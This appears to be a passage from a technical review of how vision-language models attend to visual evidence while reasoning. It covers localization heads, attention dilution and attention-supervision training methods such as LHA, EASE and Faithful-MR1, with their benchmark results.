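Wang and colleagues compared these positions in Qwen3.5-4B. They took 200 questions that the model answered correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, and kept one right and one wrong response to each. They then ran the responses through the model again and recorded its ten top-ranked localization heads at "fact tokens", which name an annotated object or state a count. They measured how strongly the heads preferred the evidence:

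$$\text{preference}=\frac{p(G)}{p(G)+p(B)}$$

Here $p(G)$ is the share of a head's image attention that falls on the object's box, and $p(B)$ is the share that falls on a background area of the same size. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 0.50.

The average preference was about 0.75 at fact tokens but 0.50 at the token that states the final answer. If the reasoning already contains "the kite is blue", the model can take the color from that text without looking at the kite again. Someone who saw only a map drawn at the answer would wrongly conclude that the model had never found the object.

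The answer token isn't always neutral. The preference at that token was 0.59 in the V\* and TreeBench responses described earlier, where Wang and colleagues counted all the annotated boxes for a question as evidence.

### Taking the picture away halfway through

*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) supports the idea that models do much of their reading of the image early. In eight models, attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined. The researchers also deleted all the image tokens partway through the response, so the model had to finish from text alone. The table shows accuracy for two of the models.

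| Benchmark and model | Image kept | Deleted after 50 tokens | After 100 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicVista, Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.9 | 34.4 | 42.9 | 49.1 |
| LogicVista, Qwen3-VL-32B | 51.6 | 27.9 | 35.5 | 46.0 |
| WeMath, Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.3 | 64.6 | 69.9 | 71.7 |
| HallusionBench, Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8 | 73.9 | 73.6 | 73.9 |

On the logic and mathematics questions, deleting the image after 50 tokens lowers scores a lot, and deleting it after 200 lowers them much less. The larger model still loses 5.6 points at 200, so it apparently still uses the image after that point. The last figure for HallusionBench means little, because most answers there probably end before token 200.

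Late in a response, a model can also follow the text it has already written when the picture contradicts it. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models reason about one picture, then replaced it with a similar picture that had a different correct answer. They added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the reasoning and let the models continue.

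Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8 percent of the questions correctly when given only the second picture, but 34.1 percent after the swap. When the user sent a new message asking it to look again, accuracy recovered to 85.4 percent. The model could still read the new picture after its long reasoning, but its own remark about checking didn't make it do so. Attention to the image also rose much more after the user's request than after the model's remark.

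Smaller models can behave differently. Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B attends to the image only intermittently while it reasons about a chart, then sharply when it answers. Its total attention to the image during its short answers was 0.875 times the total during all the reasoning before them. It also tended to favor the correct answer before it began reasoning. In such a model, the answer may be a good place to read the attention map. However, the attention figures measure only how much attention goes to the image, not where in the image it goes.

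### How the preference weakens

In Qwen3.5-4B, the preference for the evidence at fact tokens fell from 0.77 in the first half of the reasoning to 0.72 in the second. In a larger set of responses to training questions, the share of image attention inside the evidence box fell from 53 percent in the first quarter to 40 percent in the last.

The heads also attend less to the image as a whole. Wang and colleagues separate two causes of this decline. If $m$ is the fraction of a head's attention on the image, then, leaving out attention sinks,

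$$m=\sigma(\Delta+\ln n_{\text{image}}-\ln n_{\text{text}}),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $n$ counts the tokens of each kind and $\Delta$ measures how much better the image tokens match the head's query than the text tokens do. Suppose a head gives the image 80 percent of its attention when there are 300 text tokens, which is odds of 4 to 1. With 3,000 text tokens and the same $\Delta$, the odds are 0.4 to 1, and the image gets 29 percent. This is dilution by the growing text.

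In the top four localization heads, $\Delta$ also fell by 0.43 for each unit of $\ln n_{\text{text}}$. A tenfold increase in text therefore reduces the odds by a further factor of about 2.7, which leaves the image with 13 percent in this example.

To test whether the lost attention matters, the researchers canceled the dilution by adding $\ln(n_{\text{text}}/n_0)$ to these heads' scores for image tokens, where $n_0$ is the number of text tokens in the prompt. Attending more to the image in general didn't help. Accuracy over V\*, HR-Bench 4K and TreeBench was 74.2 percent with the change and 74.1 percent without it.

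On V\* and TreeBench, the heads' preference for the right place within the image weakened equally in correct and incorrect responses, though this weakening could still cause errors. Some of it may be harmless, because later parts of the reasoning often repeat facts the model has already written down.

### Training the heads to look at the evidence

If poor selection causes errors, training the heads to attend to the evidence should correct some of those errors. Wang and colleagues trained the heads this way with Localization-Head Alignment (LHA), which supervises the same ten heads at fact tokens. They had chosen these heads without considering whether the model's answers were right.

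In "the kite is blue", the supervised position is the one just before "kite", because that is where the model predicts the word. The loss for one head at that position is

$$s=\ln\frac{p(G)}{p(B)},\qquad L=-\ln\sigma(s)=-\ln\frac{p(G)}{p(G)+p(B)}$$

where $G$ contains the image tokens on the kite and $B$ contains an equal number of background tokens. The score $s$ is the log-odds of the preference defined above.

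Suppose the head puts 3 percent of its image attention on the kite and 1 percent on the background area. Then $s=\ln 3\approx 1.10$, the preference is 0.75, and the loss is $-\ln 0.75\approx 0.29$. If training raises the kite's share to 6 percent and leaves the background at 1 percent, the loss falls to 0.15. Equal shares give a loss of $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, whatever the size of the box.

The total amount of attention on the image doesn't affect this loss. Each attention weight has the form $e^{z_v}/Z$, where $z_v$ is the head's score for token $v$ and $Z$ is the softmax normalizer, the sum of $e^{z}$ over all text and image tokens. In the ratio, $Z$ cancels:

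$$\frac{p(G)}{p(B)}=\frac{\sum_{v\in G}e^{z_v}/Z}{\sum_{v\in B}e^{z_v}/Z}=\frac{\sum_{v\in G}e^{z_v}}{\sum_{v\in B}e^{z_v}}$$

More text or a stronger attention sink changes $Z$ but not the loss. The head can reduce the loss only by attending more to the kite relative to the background, not by attending more to the whole picture.

The cancellation also has a drawback, because the loss doesn't depend on how the head attends to the rest of the image. A head with 3 percent of its attention on the kite, 1 percent on the background area and 96 percent on a bird elsewhere has the same loss as in the example above.

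Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate 65 correct responses it wrote itself, mostly to counting questions. The attention loss applies to 44 fact tokens in 15 of these responses. The background tokens in this stage are the ones nearest the object, so the loss mostly teaches the heads to separate an object from its immediate surroundings. The loss changes only the heads' queries, which determine what they look for.

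The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to each question, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The same attention loss applies to fact tokens in the correct responses, this time with background tokens from random places. After training, the model needs no boxes or extra passes.

### What the training achieved

The table shows accuracy on the 1,396 questions in the three benchmarks. The last two rows share a reinforcement-learning setup that differs slightly from the one used in the two rows above.

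| Training | Accuracy | Average response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 4,678 |
| Imitation | 74.7 | 3,730 |
| Imitation with attention loss | 76.1 | 3,940 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement | 74.4 | 3,876 |
| Imitation with attention loss, then reinforcement | 76.1 | 3,112 |
| Attention loss in the first stage only | 75.7 | 3,709 |
| Attention loss in both stages (LHA) | 76.6 | 3,541 |

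The full method gained 2.5 points over the untrained model, but part of that could come from training of any kind. The best-supported comparison is between two models that went through imitation and then the same reinforcement learning, and differed only in whether the first stage included the attention loss. The loss added 1.8 points before rounding, with a 95 percent interval of 0.5 to 2.9. Fewer responses running out of space don't fully explain the gain, because it also appeared where both models finished their responses.

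Keeping the attention loss during reinforcement learning added another 0.9 points, but the interval (−0.5 to 2.2) includes zero. These intervals also understate the uncertainty, because they reflect the choice of questions but not the variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues trained each reinforcement-learning version only once.

Training shifted the heads' attention toward the evidence. On a fixed set of correct responses, their preference for it rose from 0.76 to 0.86 during the second stage, but stayed at 0.76 without the attention loss. Rewards for correct answers evidently don't produce this shift on their own. When all the responses to a question are correct, the reward doesn't distinguish between them and so provides no training signal, but the attention loss still does.

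The change carried over to V\*, which was not part of the training. The share of the heads' image attention that fell inside the evidence boxes rose from 7.6 to 12.6 percent, measured at the words that name objects in the untrained model's reasoning. But accuracy on V\* was only 1.8 points (about three or four questions) higher than when the second stage left out the attention loss.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which answers directly, shows an even larger contrast. With supervision at the answer token, the evidence share on V\* rose from 19 to 56 percent. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 53.0 percent on V\* and TreeBench, compared with 50.5 percent for a version trained without the attention loss, a gain of 2.5 points (interval 0.3 to 4.7). The 56 percent is inflated because it comes from the five heads with the highest share on each question, but the shift in attention was still large and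 corrected few errors.

### Did better looking cause the gain?

Wang and colleagues didn't train a version with misplaced boxes or random heads, so some of LHA's gain could come from side effects of the extra loss. *Attend to Evidence* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a control for a related method, EASE, which supervises the attention map averaged over all heads in one layer, two-thirds of the way through the model. EASE turns each evidence box into a smooth target that is highest at the center. During reinforcement learning, it pulls the attention of up to 64 tokens in each correct response toward that target.

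EASE raised the average accuracy of three Qwen models on 11 benchmarks by 2.5 to 3.1 points compared with the same reinforcement learning without it. On three of these benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 79.6 percent without the attention loss, 81.8 percent with it, and 76.2 percent when the targets were placed at random. Where the targets are matters, although the low score with random targets may partly reflect harm from training the model to look at the wrong thing.

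Another test links the gain more directly to attention. On 1,000 new questions, Hu, Wang and colleagues suppressed attention to the visual evidence in the supervised layer and moved it to other image tokens. Accuracy fell from 82.3 to 74.4 percent with EASE and from 79.0 to 74.8 percent without it, which erased EASE's 3.3-point lead. When they suppressed the same amount of attention to other parts of the image, EASE still led by 2.9 points. Most of its advantage on these questions therefore probably depends on attention to the visual evidence in that layer.

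Other groups have had trouble reproducing the gain. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with EASE, it scored 73.6 percent, the same as with the underlying reinforcement learning alone. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (Berger, Chechik and Dalal, 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B trained with EASE averaged 62.9 percent over 25 benchmarks, compared with 63.5 percent for the paper's own training without any attention reward. These results suggest that the gain depends on the setup, but they don't refute the original ones, because both groups were testing EASE as a competitor to their own method, on different training data.

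Berger and colleagues' own method also shows that rewarding attention doesn't guarantee that it will change. The method rewards two heads for attending to whatever the model is describing at that point in its reasoning. The average score rose from 63.5 to 64.3 percent. But when the researchers ran the same text through the model before and after training, the two heads' attention to the described regions hadn't increased, and the average across all heads in the layer had increased only slightly.

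The model had mostly changed what it wrote. Its reasoning became shorter and referred to larger regions, which are easier to match. LHA's attention measurements avoid this problem because they use fixed text. But the reasoning also became shorter with LHA, so changes in the reasoning could still explain part of the accuracy gain.

### How many errors better looking removes

Zeroing four localization heads lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by 13.2 points more than zeroing four random heads did, while training ten localization heads raised it by at most 2.5 points. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because zeroing a head removes everything it contributes, whereas training only strengthens a tendency it already had.

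Still, the gain is only about a tenth of the number of errors. The untrained model got 361 of the 1,396 questions wrong, and the full method answered about 35 more correctly. This fits the earlier finding that the same model gained almost nothing overall on V\* and TreeBench when it received only the evidence tokens. Better selection apparently fixes some of the model's errors but leaves most of them.

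Low resolution doesn't seem to be the main cause of the remaining errors either, at least where the heads find the target. When Wang and colleagues added close-ups around the places the aligned model attended to, its accuracy rose only from 76.1 to 76.6 percent.

Some errors arise after the model has read the picture correctly. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) tests a method meant to improve both how a model reads the image and how it uses what it has read. The method first adds a special token before the reasoning and trains that token to put 80 percent of its attention on the evidence. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which correct responses can earn an extra reward. The reward depends on whether the response tokens that rely on the evidence attend to the image more than twice as strongly as the other tokens do. The method identifies these tokens by masking the evidence and finding which predictions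 change.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 48.6 percent across seven benchmarks with ordinary training on the same data, 49.2 percent with the special token, and 51.3 percent with both the token and the extra reward. Most of the gain therefore came from the reward, which depends on how much these tokens attend to the image, not on where in the image they attend.

That seems to conflict with the finding that more image attention didn't help Qwen3.5-4B. *From Narrow to Panoramic Vision* (2026) also reports an average gain of 7.0 percent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B from training the model to attend more to the image, but the method also uses specially made training data, which may account for some of the gain. The Qwen3.5-4B test raised image attention throughout the response, without training, while *Faithful-MR1* rewards it at the tokens where the picture matters.

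*Faithful-MR1* also measures how often models use the facts they read. On 788 geometry problems, another AI model checked which of the necessary visual facts each response stated correctly and whether the response relied on them. Vision-SR1-7B, a model trained to describe pictures accurately, stated 74.6 percent of the facts but used 49.4 percent of those it stated. The model trained with *Faithful-MR1* stated fewer facts (61.3 percent) but used 66.7 percent of those it stated. It answered 45.1 percent of the problems correctly, compared with 41.8 percent for Vision-SR1-7B.

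However, accuracy must also depend on parts of the reasoning other than the use of facts. Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B stated and used facts about as often as a version trained with another method, but it answered 26.5 percent of the problems correctly, compared with 41.9 percent for the trained version.

In one of the geometry problems, Vision-SR1 correctly read an angle as 55 degrees. Later in the same solution, it used 125 degrees for that angle and got the answer wrong.
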